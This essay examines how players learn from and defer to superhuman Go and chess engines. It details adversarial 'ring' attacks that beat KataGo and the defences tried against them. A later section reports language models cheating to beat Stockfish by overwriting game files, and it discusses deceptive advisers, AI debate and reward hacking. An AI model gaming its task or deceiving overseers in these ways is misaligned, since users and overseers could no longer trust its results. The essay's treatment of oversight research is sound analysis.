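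Sometimes an engine finds a win that no person could have used. In game 6 of the 2018 world championship match in London, Fabiano Caruana, playing Black, had an extra piece against Carlsen in an endgame that looked drawn. Sesse, a powerful computer that ran Stockfish for online viewers, found a forced win roughly 30 moves long. It began with a bishop move on move 68 and soon required Caruana to put his knight on g1, where it would be trapped. Kasparov wrote on Twitter that no human would willingly trap his own knight that way, and that officials would have sent for metal detectors if Caruana had done it. Caruana played a different move, and the game ended in a draw.

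Caruana did nothing wrong by human standards. Even a player who knew the first move and had a 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten further exact moves would have won only about one game in three. Viewers knew from the engine's evaluation that Black was winning, but this was true only for a player who could also see the evaluation.

### Is winning enough?

*Notes on Chess and AI*, an essay by a strong chess player, defends learning engine moves without understanding them. It argues that "the goal of playing chess is to win chess games," not to pursue art, understanding or strategic brilliance. On this view, the best players are right to use whatever resources they have, and it doesn't matter whether a winning move came from insight or from a file of engine moves.

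This is a good answer to Lee Sedol's complaint about answer keys, at least for professionals, who win prize money for results rather than for understanding their moves. But it doesn't settle how a competitor should prepare, because understanding also affects results. If understanding raises the chance of finding each reply in the earlier example from 0.8 to 0.95, the engine's first choice becomes worth almost 56 per cent, which makes it better than the simple move.

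The player still has to decide whether understanding a line is worth the time, since an evening spent on it could go into memorising five others. Memorising is the better use of time if opponents usually stay in the prepared lines and those lines end in something concrete. Understanding matters more if opponents have the same engine and leave the prepared lines on purpose, as Carlsen does. The essay is right about the goal, but a player who accepts it may still need to understand quite a lot.

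The defence also doesn't apply to players who are trying to improve. The result of a single game hardly matters to a student, and even a winning move can be a bad choice if playing it doesn't help them learn.

### Students who can ask for the move

Vazquez Nuñez reports that about half the students at a Go school had used an engine during some game, and about one in ten did so habitually. Most believed they were still choosing their own moves.

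Students who chose among an engine's suggested moves were thinking in a narrow sense, because they still had to pick one. But a student who picks from a list of three good moves gets no practice at finding those moves. The figures are one person's estimates for one school, and students have a reason to tell a teacher or a friend that they were really thinking. We also can't tell from this account whether using an engine held students back, because weaker or less motivated students may have been more tempted to use one.

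Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD tested this with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani in a field experiment on chess students. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, they recruited 216 chess club members, all with at least a year of training and about half aged 18 or younger. For 12 weeks the students trained at home against an engine set to their level, alongside their normal coaching, and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

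The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. As Poulidis explains in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the program alerted both groups when a position contained an important opportunity, without revealing the move. After the student moved, it either confirmed the choice or showed the better move and explained it. The only difference was that the second group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

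INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students without the button improved their performance by 64 per cent and students with it by 30 per cent. The students with the button had played better during training and did worse only when they had to play without help. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* adds that the difference remained in tests some weeks after the training ended.

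This is much stronger evidence than the account of the Go school, because students got the button at random, so differences in talent or seriousness can't explain the result. It is also evidence against the idea that players would learn from engines if the moves came with explanations. The button showed the move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation, and the students who had it still learned less. Explanations apparently help little if someone has not yet tried to solve the problem.

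### Why did the button do so much harm?

Students with the button improved less partly because they practised less, playing 24 per cent fewer training games. Many said that using it spoiled their sense of achievement. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this alone would have reduced it from 64 to about 49 per cent, and the remaining fall to 30 would have come from learning less in each game. The real relationship is unlikely to be so simple, but lost practice probably accounts for a substantial part, but not all, of the shortfall.

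The researchers attribute the rest to the button replacing useful effort. The losses came from requests in positions that were difficult for the student but within reach. Asking about trivial positions, or ones far too hard, made little difference. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result because the students chose when to ask, and someone who gives up on a manageable position may differ in other ways from someone who keeps trying.

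The students knew what was happening. One told the researchers that using the button would not help them win games against humans later. Yet requests rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last, or one every three or four moves. Stronger players also relied on the button too much. Students who had spent more hours on chess before the study lost less learning, but even they would have learned more without the button. According to Glessmer, 40 per cent of students in the button group wanted no tips at all in any future training, which was the most popular answer.

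They may have drawn the wrong lesson, because the group that got only alerts did well. An alert shows a player that the position deserves a long look, which no opponent will do in a tournament, but the player still has to find the move. Both groups in the experiment also improved more than club members who did not take part, which suggests that some help is useful. That comparison is less reliable, since people who sign up for 12 weeks of extra training are probably keener, and they also played more chess.

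Bastani suggests that training programs could make students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limit how many hints they can request. The experiment didn't test either idea. A delay might help only students who get interested in the position while they wait.

### Reviewing the game afterwards

Most serious players use engines after a game instead of during it, and one might expect this to work better because the player has already struggled with every position. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied this post-game use with more than five years of data on 52,000 Lichess players. Lichess lets anyone have an engine review a finished game, mark the mistakes and show the best moves.

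Players who used this feature improved more than those who did not, but the average benefit disappeared once Riedl and Bogert adjusted for the users' greater initial motivation and skill. Better players used the reviews more often and got more out of them, so the feature widened the skill gap. Players' choices also became more alike, much as Go professionals' openings did.

The missing benefit is only weak evidence that reviews don't help, because the average player had the engine review just 1.2 of their first 50 games, and most reviewed none. One or two reviews would be unlikely to make a measurable difference. The data also don't record how players used the reviews. Some probably replayed the position and tested their own idea, while others only glanced at the graph.

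Access to an engine does seem to help professionals. Players with access closed the gap between their moves and the engine's by about 0.28 percentage points a move more than those without. The Korean Go professionals who missed out on the improvement during military service might have fallen behind only because they trained less. But Shin and colleagues found that service had not significantly widened the gap for professionals who served before strong engines existed. This makes it more likely that the later soldiers fell behind because they had no engine.

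These findings are compatible if the benefit depends on what a player does before and after looking at the answer. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Their improvement was less related to how often they asked for help than to whether they kept reasoning for themselves. But participants chose how to use the help, so those who kept reasoning may have been the ones who would have improved most anyway.

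## When is a superhuman engine wrong?

A player who thinks hard about a position before looking at the engine's answer still depends on that answer being right, and it usually is. Morse, talking to Lantz in *Go Lives*, estimates that a perfect player with no special knowledge of KataGo's weaknesses would beat it by less than 14 points a game, and perhaps by no more than an ordinary komi of about 7.5. KataGo makes about 125 moves in a long game, so it would lose roughly a tenth of a point per move on average. But in a few kinds of position, KataGo has made mistakes that lost it more than 100 points and that a near-beginner could have avoided.

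### A weak program that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against copies of KataGo that did not learn from their losses, and it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

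The researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired KataGo, which exposed a more serious weakness.

The second adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones link up into a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe, often until one move before the adversary captures it. These are the results against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

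| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 playouts. With 10 million playouts, it needs more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate in the last row could easily be 60 or 80 per cent.

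The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays at the level of a novice. It played over 2,300 games on the Go server KGS and ended up with a rank of around 17 kyu. One of the researchers, who is a novice, also beat it.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a typical game. KataGo's win rate was above 90 per cent by move 9 because the adversary had opened so badly. At move 20 the adversary began a square of four stones that any strong player would consider dead. From move 74 it used these stones to help surround KataGo's group. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the group and won by a huge margin with a simple move that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found.

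In another game, KataGo's win rate fell from 91 per cent at move 248 to less than 1 per cent at its next turn. By move 254 it was back above 99 per cent, and it collapsed and recovered once more before the adversary captured the group at move 273.

### A human learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a 6-dan amateur, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program available on KGS at the time, and also beat it after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. Nine stones are worth more than 100 points, and a human professional with that advantage would practically never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 playouts a move.

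The adversary's moves came without explanations too, but Pelrine worked out a principle from them: get the engine to build a ring, surround it, and secure enough of the remaining board that capturing the ring wins the game. The method worked against different engines and from different starting positions, so Pelrine had clearly understood it rather than memorised a sequence. Nam Chi-hyung says top players have not yet reached that kind of understanding of KataGo's good moves. A single large blunder is probably much easier to understand than thousands of slightly better judgements.

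Professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. People already knew it existed, though. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, David Wu recalls testing several engines on ring-shaped groups in 2020 or 2021 and finding that they all misjudged the same positions. But to exploit a rare shape that an engine misjudges, a player also has to make it appear in every game, and the adversary learned to do this in training.

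### Why the ring looked safe

Wu's explanation starts with liberties, the empty intersections next to a group of stones. When two groups surround each other, the one that runs out of liberties first usually dies, so an engine has to count them.

KataGo's network was mostly convolutional, so at each layer every point on the board receives information mainly from its neighbours. In the LessWrong thread *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing totals along a chain of stones. If it has counted three liberties to the east of a stone, and the stone adds one more, the network passes a total of four to the stone's western neighbour. This works if the chain has ends, but in a ring the total travels all the way round, and the network may count the same liberties two or three times.

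Suppose a ring has 6 liberties and the stones around it have 9. The ring is 3 short and will die. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets 12 and the ring seems to win the race by 3, so the network treats the ring as safe and KataGo plays elsewhere.

Wu supported this explanation by editing positions. The misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the stones inside it remained surrounded. Whether the ring's liberties lay inside or outside made no difference. He was more than 70 per cent confident that the explanation was broadly right, but said that nobody had proved it.

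Wu later gave a second possible cause in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players judge whether a group has the two eyes it needs by looking at the points diagonally next to each eye. That rule of thumb fails for a group that loops back on itself, where two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. Humans make this mistake too, but most understand it once someone explains it.

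### Why self-play did not correct the error

An engine that learns from self-play can correct an evaluation only if its games show that the evaluation was wrong. For a ring, one copy of the engine has to build it, and the other has to surround it and keep attacking until it is captured. But both copies use the same network. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, the attacking copy has no reason to surround it and the defending copy has no reason to protect it. The ring then survives, its owner often wins, and the result seems to confirm the mistaken evaluation.

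Large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason are also rare. Wu estimates that they occur in fewer than 1 game in 1,000. A training run of 4.2 million games, the size of KataGo's main run in 2019, would include at most about 4,200 such games, and their rings would differ in size, eyes and liberties.

Self-play is probably not the only cause, though. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players and tested both on 24 of the adversary's games. The attack still had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding against the ordinary convolutional network, which had never learned from self-play. People rarely build large rings either, so the lack of examples may matter more than the source of the games.

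The other network mixed convolutional layers with transformer layers, in which every point can exchange information with every other point at once. This greatly reduced the old attack's chance of success, to 24 per cent, but the test didn't include a new adversary trained against the mixed network.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, the KataGo project began setting up 0.08 per cent of its self-play games with a ring already on the board, so both copies had to play on from there and learn from the result. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 playouts. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 playouts.

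Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again on later networks and also tested two other defences. In the second, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it, nine times in all. In the third, they built a new engine with a transformer in place of the convolutional network. It reached roughly the level of top humans with 32,768 playouts and won two of three games against professionals.

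| Defence | Playouts per move | Win rate of a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

In every row, the defence failed to stop a new attack. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because each engine faced a different adversary and the researchers trained some adversaries for longer than others. The defences still helped. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent of its games when KataGo had 65,536 playouts, while the original attack had won most of its games even at 10 million.

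The nine rounds of retraining show how poorly KataGo generalised. Each new version learned to beat the latest adversary, usually more than 95 per cent of the time. The next adversary then changed the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it. A person would hardly notice these changes and could defend against every variant in the same way. The transformer engine also failed, so convolutional layers are unlikely to be the main cause, though they may contribute.

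One adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It gets KataGo to sacrifice two stones in a position where KataGo would normally capture one back. Here the recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and one of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. This attack won 91 per cent of its games when KataGo had 512 playouts, and fewer when KataGo searched further. The rule against repetition presumably matters so rarely in this shape that KataGo had learned to ignore it.

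### Errors that nobody provoked

Engines also fail at positions that people composed long before computers. The best-known example is problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. It is perhaps the hardest Go problem ever composed. Huge groups race to capture each other with no move to spare, and a small choice early on can decide the outcome 100 moves later. People have published books about it without settling the answer.

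In 2019, engines that could beat any professional missed most of the key moves. Wu tried to fix this and described his attempt on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that ran the project. He trained KataGo's strongest network for another week on 28 graphics processors. About 70 per cent of the new self-play games were on the problem, and the rest were ordinary games. Most of the games on the problem began partway through, from positions in earlier human solutions or in KataGo's own preferred lines. Wu didn't tell KataGo which moves humans thought were best. He adjusted the komi to keep the positions roughly even, so that a single point could decide the game.

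By the end of the week, KataGo had found most of the surprising moves in the human solution, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves. Black wins by 3 points in the best human line, but KataGo estimated that White wins by 1 or 2 after the new moves. Early human analysis supported these moves without fully confirming them. KataGo was still badly wrong in a few side lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on the right move.

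A week of extra training thus turned a complete failure into probably the best analysis of the problem so far. But somebody first had to know that the engines were failing, and many of the starting positions came from centuries of human study and would never have arisen in ordinary self-play. The training also didn't fix the wider problem, since KataGo's later networks still misjudged rings.

Ladders, one of the first tactics a beginner learns, also gave AlphaZero-style engines trouble, because a network has to follow a zigzag of stones across the whole board. KataGo's developer got around this by calculating which stones are caught in a ladder and giving the network the result. Engines once had a similar weakness in the flying knife joseki, which developers have since dealt with.

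KataGo makes errors on small boards as well. When Wu used it to build a collection of opening lines for the 9-by-9 board, it kept finding refutations of its own moves, so he spent months training a special network. Years later, *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reported that most of the main lines stayed the same after much deeper analysis, but the evaluations of some moves that had looked nearly as good changed greatly. On endgame puzzles with exact solutions, Husna found that stronger networks chose better moves, though KataGo still had difficulty matching the solver.

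### Fortresses in chess

A chess engine can overrate an advantage that can't be turned into a win. In a fortress, the side with less material has a set-up that the opponent can't break down. Suppose White has a king, a light-squared bishop and a pawn on the h-file, while Black has only a king, on h8. White is 4 points ahead by the beginner's count. But the pawn has to reach h8 to become a queen, and h8 is a dark square, so the bishop can never drive the king away. White can only move pieces back and forth or leave Black without a legal move, and both lead to a draw.

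Engines can now play this example correctly without evaluating it themselves, because they can look it up in databases of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces. These databases don't cover fuller boards, where even an extra rook may be useless if locked pawns leave no way through. A search can look at millions of positions and find White a rook ahead in all of them. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move, but an engine may have to search 100 single moves ahead to find it. White can delay the draw even further by moving a spare pawn.

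When an engine gives one side a large advantage, a chess player can test that evaluation by following the engine's recommended moves for 20 or 30 turns. A winning position should normally lead to a capture, a dangerous pawn or an attack on the king. If the evaluation stays about the same and the pieces only move back and forth, the position may well be a fortress.

Results in correspondence chess are weak evidence of how much a human can still add to an engine. Players usually have days for each move, and the main international federation allows them to use engines. At the top level, the great majority of games end in draws, which suggests that it has become very hard to out-prepare another careful person with an engine. The draws don't show that the humans add nothing, because a player who overrules the engine may turn a slightly worse position into an equal one in a game that would have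 been drawn anyway.

Wins still happen, but they don't show whether overruling the engine helped, because the winner may have had better hardware or more patience. A fair test would have the same engine play one set of games alone and another with a human allowed to overrule it, using the same openings and computing time. Researchers would then count how many of the human's changes helped and how many did harm.

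### Do the remaining faults matter?

Morse finds attacks like the ring boring. He expects that many exist, and that people exploited this one first because it was easy to understand. But developers can train KataGo on whatever it gets wrong, so he thinks each fault won't last long. He doesn't think hunting for them is really about Go. Shin didn't use the ring in his 2026 match, and Morse thinks it would have been lame if he had.

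For ordinary play, Morse is mostly right. Large rings are so rare in professional games that one makes the news, and the original trick no longer works against a current KataGo. Even the newer attacks are hard to use by hand. Pelrine reproduced one against the December 2023 network when it was not searching, but the attack required much greater precision when the network searched more. Developers also have an advantage once they know about an attack, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them in the nine rounds of retraining.

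But Morse's argument covers only faults that have already been found. Tseng and colleagues point out that every defended engine fell to a new attack, often one that needed only a small fraction of the defender's computing power. Developers have to defend against every variant of an attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks, or a training method that generalises better, might eventually protect a Go engine completely.

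Wu's account lies between the two. He says KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but the underlying problem is still unsolved. Races between groups vary in their liberties, eyes and repeated captures, and sometimes involve three or four groups, so training on thousands of examples still leaves some combination that the network gets wrong.

The KataGo project released new transformer networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, which sells analysis that uses these networks, says in *Transformers are here* that they misread complicated fights less often, but it mentions no tests on rings. The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well the 2026 networks would withstand a new adversary.

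### When should a player distrust the engine?

Players have little reason to doubt an engine's move just because it looks strange in a common type of position. KataGo has played such positions against itself millions of times, and its remaining errors are mostly too small for anyone but a player like Shin to dispute. The known large failures in Go involve big groups racing to capture each other, groups that loop back on themselves, rare effects of the rules, and composed problems. By the earlier Bayes calculation, a player's objection is far more likely to be right in a type of position that the engine often misjudges.

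The win rate gives no warning of an error, since KataGo's was often above 99 per cent just before it lost. Large swings in the win rate from one move to the next are a better sign, especially if nothing obvious has happened on the board.

A longer search is less reassuring in these positions than in ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had erred with 1,600 playouts, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games against a stronger adversary, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion playouts. Checking with a second engine may not help much either, because Leela Zero and several others misjudged the same kind of group.

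A Go player can instead count the liberties by hand or edit the position as Wu did. If opening a small gap in the ring completely changes the engine's evaluation, even though the same groups are still surrounded and have about as many liberties as before, the player should trust the count over the engine.

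## What does the case say about deferring to superhuman advice outside games?

Go and chess suit deference for several reasons that have little to do with how strong the engines are, and any of these reasons may be missing outside games. For example, a Go player who doubts an engine's evaluation can test it on the board, but people who take advice about a medical treatment or an investment can seldom check it so easily.

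### Why it was reasonable to trust an engine

KataGo is trained to win under the rules of Go, which is also the player's goal, and it can only choose legal moves. A system that gets its goal in words and has more ways to act may reach the goal in a way nobody wanted. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told several language models to beat Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. Fortune (2025) reports that many of them cheated, either by using Stockfish to find their own moves or by overwriting the game's files. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* quotes the working notes of one model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which describe its task as "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". When a system's goal may differ from the user's, somebody has to check how the system got its result as well as whether the result is good.

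A game also ends within hours, and nobody disputes who won. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people don't find out whether advice was right. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer with some participants and for a wrong one with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time on the last question, compared with 21 per cent for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the model that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive, at 48 per cent compared with 38 per cent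 for the one that had always been right.

When results come late or remain disputed, people have to base their trust on how well the adviser answers similar questions with known answers. Someone then has to judge whether those questions are similar enough.

Engines can also play millions of games at almost no cost, which shows how often they fail. Suppose an adviser has made no serious error in n similar decisions. If its true error rate is e, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when

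$$e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so after 300 decisions without an error, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. Whether that is low enough depends on the losses. If good advice gains g and bad advice costs L, deferring pays on average when

$$(1-e)\,g > e\,L$$

If an adviser is wrong 1 per cent of the time, following it is worthwhile on average only if a mistake does no more than 99 times as much harm as good advice does good. A Go player who follows a bad recommendation loses a game at worst, so even a short record may be enough to justify trust. But if a mistake does 10,000 times as much harm as good advice usually does good, the adviser needs about 30,000 decisions without an error to show that it is reliable enough. There aren't 30,000 comparable wars or bank failures to test an adviser on. Trust there would have to rest on understanding why the advice should work, or on small trials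 that people can stop and undo. If even one error would be unbearable, people would also need some limit on the damage that doesn't depend on the adviser being right.

The calculation also assumes that the next decision resembles the earlier ones. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones was hard to see from its record until an opponent set out to create them.

Players can test any alternative move by playing it on the board, where the engine has to find a concrete reply. Talking to an adviser doesn't test its advice in the same way. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants had up to five minutes per conversation to challenge the model, yet these conversations persuaded them much more often than a bare statement of the model's answer did. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and arguing for the truth gave the model little advantage. A person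 who can't test alternatives needs someone else who can, and who doesn't depend on the same adviser.

Finally, an engine has nothing to gain from the player who consults it. If an adviser might have aims of its own, people would need evidence of its honesty before trusting it, and the tools for getting that evidence are still poor. EleutherAI, a research group that recently competed to detect lies by AI models, calls lie detection "a very new field of research". It also notes that developers can train a model to give false answers to questions it could answer correctly.

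### Deception Chess

Members of the forum LessWrong tested what happens when a chess player gets good advice and deliberately bad advice at the same time. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally win, and gets advice from three people who are stronger than both. One adviser is honest and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which one is honest. Zane, who organised the games, meant them as a model of people asking AI systems how to make AI safe without knowing which systems to trust.

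In the first game, Alex, the player, was rated roughly 800 to 900. The advisers were rated about 1500 to 1600, and Zane guessed that the opponent, a program called Komodo 12, was at 1200 to 1300. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9 per cent, so Alex would rarely have beaten Komodo without help.

Alex won, but then named the wrong adviser as the honest one, with 70 per cent confidence. He chose a user called aphyer, who had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray him later. Komodo played so badly that the game was practically over before aphyer had betrayed him.

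At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an active queen move. Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, also thought it was the best move, so he made up a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played something more cautious. An engine later showed that the queen could have been trapped. The lie had saved Alex from what might have been a losing mistake, and it made him trust Aphyer more.

Nine moves later, Zane suggested a pawn advance that gave up material for a simpler endgame he considered winning. Everyone was suspicious of the sacrifice, and Alex chose another move. AlphaGo's move 37 would probably have been rejected in this setting too, because an adviser who couldn't explain it could only have asked for trust. Suspicion can also lead to worse decisions when nobody is lying. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found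 that four AI agents choosing chess moves together played worse after a warning that one of them might be a deceiver, although none was.

Alex judged each suggestion by the position it led to, rather than trying to work out who was honest. He avoided risky positions and took agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. He said the advisers often suggested moves he recognised as good but would never have considered. This supports the hope that people can judge advice they couldn't have produced, at least when the advisers are only moderately stronger.

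The second game went worse. Max, the player, was new to chess, and his advisers were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com. Max couldn't follow lines longer than a move or two, so the advisers argued about general strategy, which made it harder for the honest one to justify his suggestions. At move 22, one of the liars suggested taking a rook with a knight. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but Max was short of time and took the rook. He lost his queen on the next move and the game soon after.

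Max was sure after the game that this adviser had been lying. Once he learned that there had been two liars, he correctly named the other with 90 per cent confidence. He still lost, whereas Alex won while trusting a liar. Max may have become sure only when he lost his queen, which was too late to change the result.

One win in two games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1 and 99 per cent. Zane also ran no control games, and would have needed the same players to play both with no advice and with three honest advisers to find out how much harm the lying advisers did. Max misunderstood chess notation and made at least one move by mistake because of it. Zane had planned more games but ran only these two.

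### Two advisers who argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to get honest answers from AI systems much more capable than the people asking. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards only the winner. The method depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

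One of their examples is a disputed move in Go. A beginner can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with a countermove, the first can reply, and so on until the game ends. The beginner then only has to count the score. The beginner sees only one of an enormous number of possible lines of play, but if both copies played their best, that line is good evidence about the others.

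The argument has a mathematical version. Let H be a check that the judge can carry out quickly. If one system gives an answer x to the question q, and an opponent may choose any reply y, the judge can settle questions of the form

$$\exists x\ \forall y\ H(q, x, y)$$

which means that some answer x passes the check whatever the opponent replies. Each further exchange adds another layer. Irving and colleagues show that with enough exchanges, and perfect play by both sides, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

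For example, suppose a system gives the wrong number of primes below one million. It must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to its total, so at least one of them is wrong too. The opponent points to a wrong half, and they divide that half again. After about 20 rounds they are down to a single number. The judge can find out who was wrong by testing whether that number is prime, without counting all the primes.

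Board games suit debate because a line of play ends in a result that neither side can dispute. Debate can still fail, though, because two copies of KataGo arguing about whether a ring of stones is safe might both miss the moves that capture it.

Deception Chess deliberately excluded this kind of test. It barred the advisers from settling an argument by playing practice games from the position, because people can't try out a real-world plan and then start again.

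A debate in words is much harder to judge. In *AI debate*, a challenge on LessWrong inspired by Zane's games, the organiser wrote both sides of an argument about a chess position and asked readers to pick a move. Three readers answered, and all three chose the weaker move, though the difference was small. One had first favoured the honest side but switched because its main line was too long to check.

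In a second position, a reader could question both sides. After many questions, the reader was 75 per cent confident in the deceptive side and played its move, which turned an advantage of about two pawns into a similar disadvantage. The reader had asked about several replies, but not about the capture that refuted the move. The organiser let each side answer only the reader's questions. In the debate that Irving and colleagues describe, the honest side could have pointed out the capture without being asked.

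### What the debate experiments found

The 2018 paper contained only a small experiment. Two programs argued about an image of a handwritten digit by revealing a few of its pixels to a simple judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59 to 89 per cent.

Later experiments used written arguments and gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier debates of one or two turns had not made judges significantly more accurate. In its own experiment, human debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debates between language models also helped weaker judges in a similar setting. Some of the benefit may have come from the quotations alone. Debate has helped less reliably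 when the judge can see all the evidence, as a player looking at a chess position can.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when debate helps. One language model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. A beginner who only reads out an engine's evaluation does not meet the second condition. A single criticism helped about as much as a longer exchange. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

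*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a short debate between two AI models, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI consultant argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

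This comparison probably makes debate look somewhat better than it is. If people give up a mistaken belief and then guess between two statements, they will be right half the time. That alone would take a group from 41.3 to 50 per cent, about half of the gain. The people who heard the consultant started just above 50 per cent, so they couldn't have gained this way. After the debates, people still chose the wrong statement more than four times in ten. Weaker AI models gained little as judges in most settings, and some became less accurate.

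Debate also seems useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its solution. The trained model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without, compared with 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

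However, the critic needed a word limit. Without one, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to go wrong in this way unless developers restrict the debaters.

So far, a second adviser seems worth having mainly when it can point to something the judge can check. A judge can check a refutation on a chessboard more often than an argument about strategy.

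### Did Go players give up their judgement?

Even an honest adviser can do harm if people stop thinking for themselves. In *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* (2026), Vazquez Nuñez argues that many Go players have willingly done so. The essay presents Go as a small-scale case of gradual disempowerment, the idea that people may lose control over their affairs by handing tasks to AI one at a time, even if no AI seizes power.

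The main evidence comes from the Go school described earlier, where students had no money or rating points to gain by using an engine. Typically, a student got stuck on a difficult move and glanced at an engine already running on a second screen. Others didn't want to look incompetent in front of their classmates, and some allowed themselves only moves that lost no more than a set number of points. In *We will happily disempower ourselves*, Collins (2026) says the case reminds him of many students in his own classes, and he warns against underestimating the appeal of the easiest option.

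Vazquez Nuñez adds that the same habit makes cheating harder to spot. People who suspect that an opponent used an engine usually check the game on their own engine, and after they see its analysis, the suspicious move seems quite natural to them.

Some commenters replied that players have always copied stronger ones. A master wins a few games with a new opening, and others take it up without really understanding it. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) likewise suggests that a player choosing between similar moves may pick the one a star has played.

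Vazquez Nuñez agrees that people outsource their thinking all the time, and has no objection to notes or flashcards. But people used to delegate mostly to other humans, and Vazquez Nuñez worries that they are now handing cultural, economic and political power to systems that are unlikely to share their interests.

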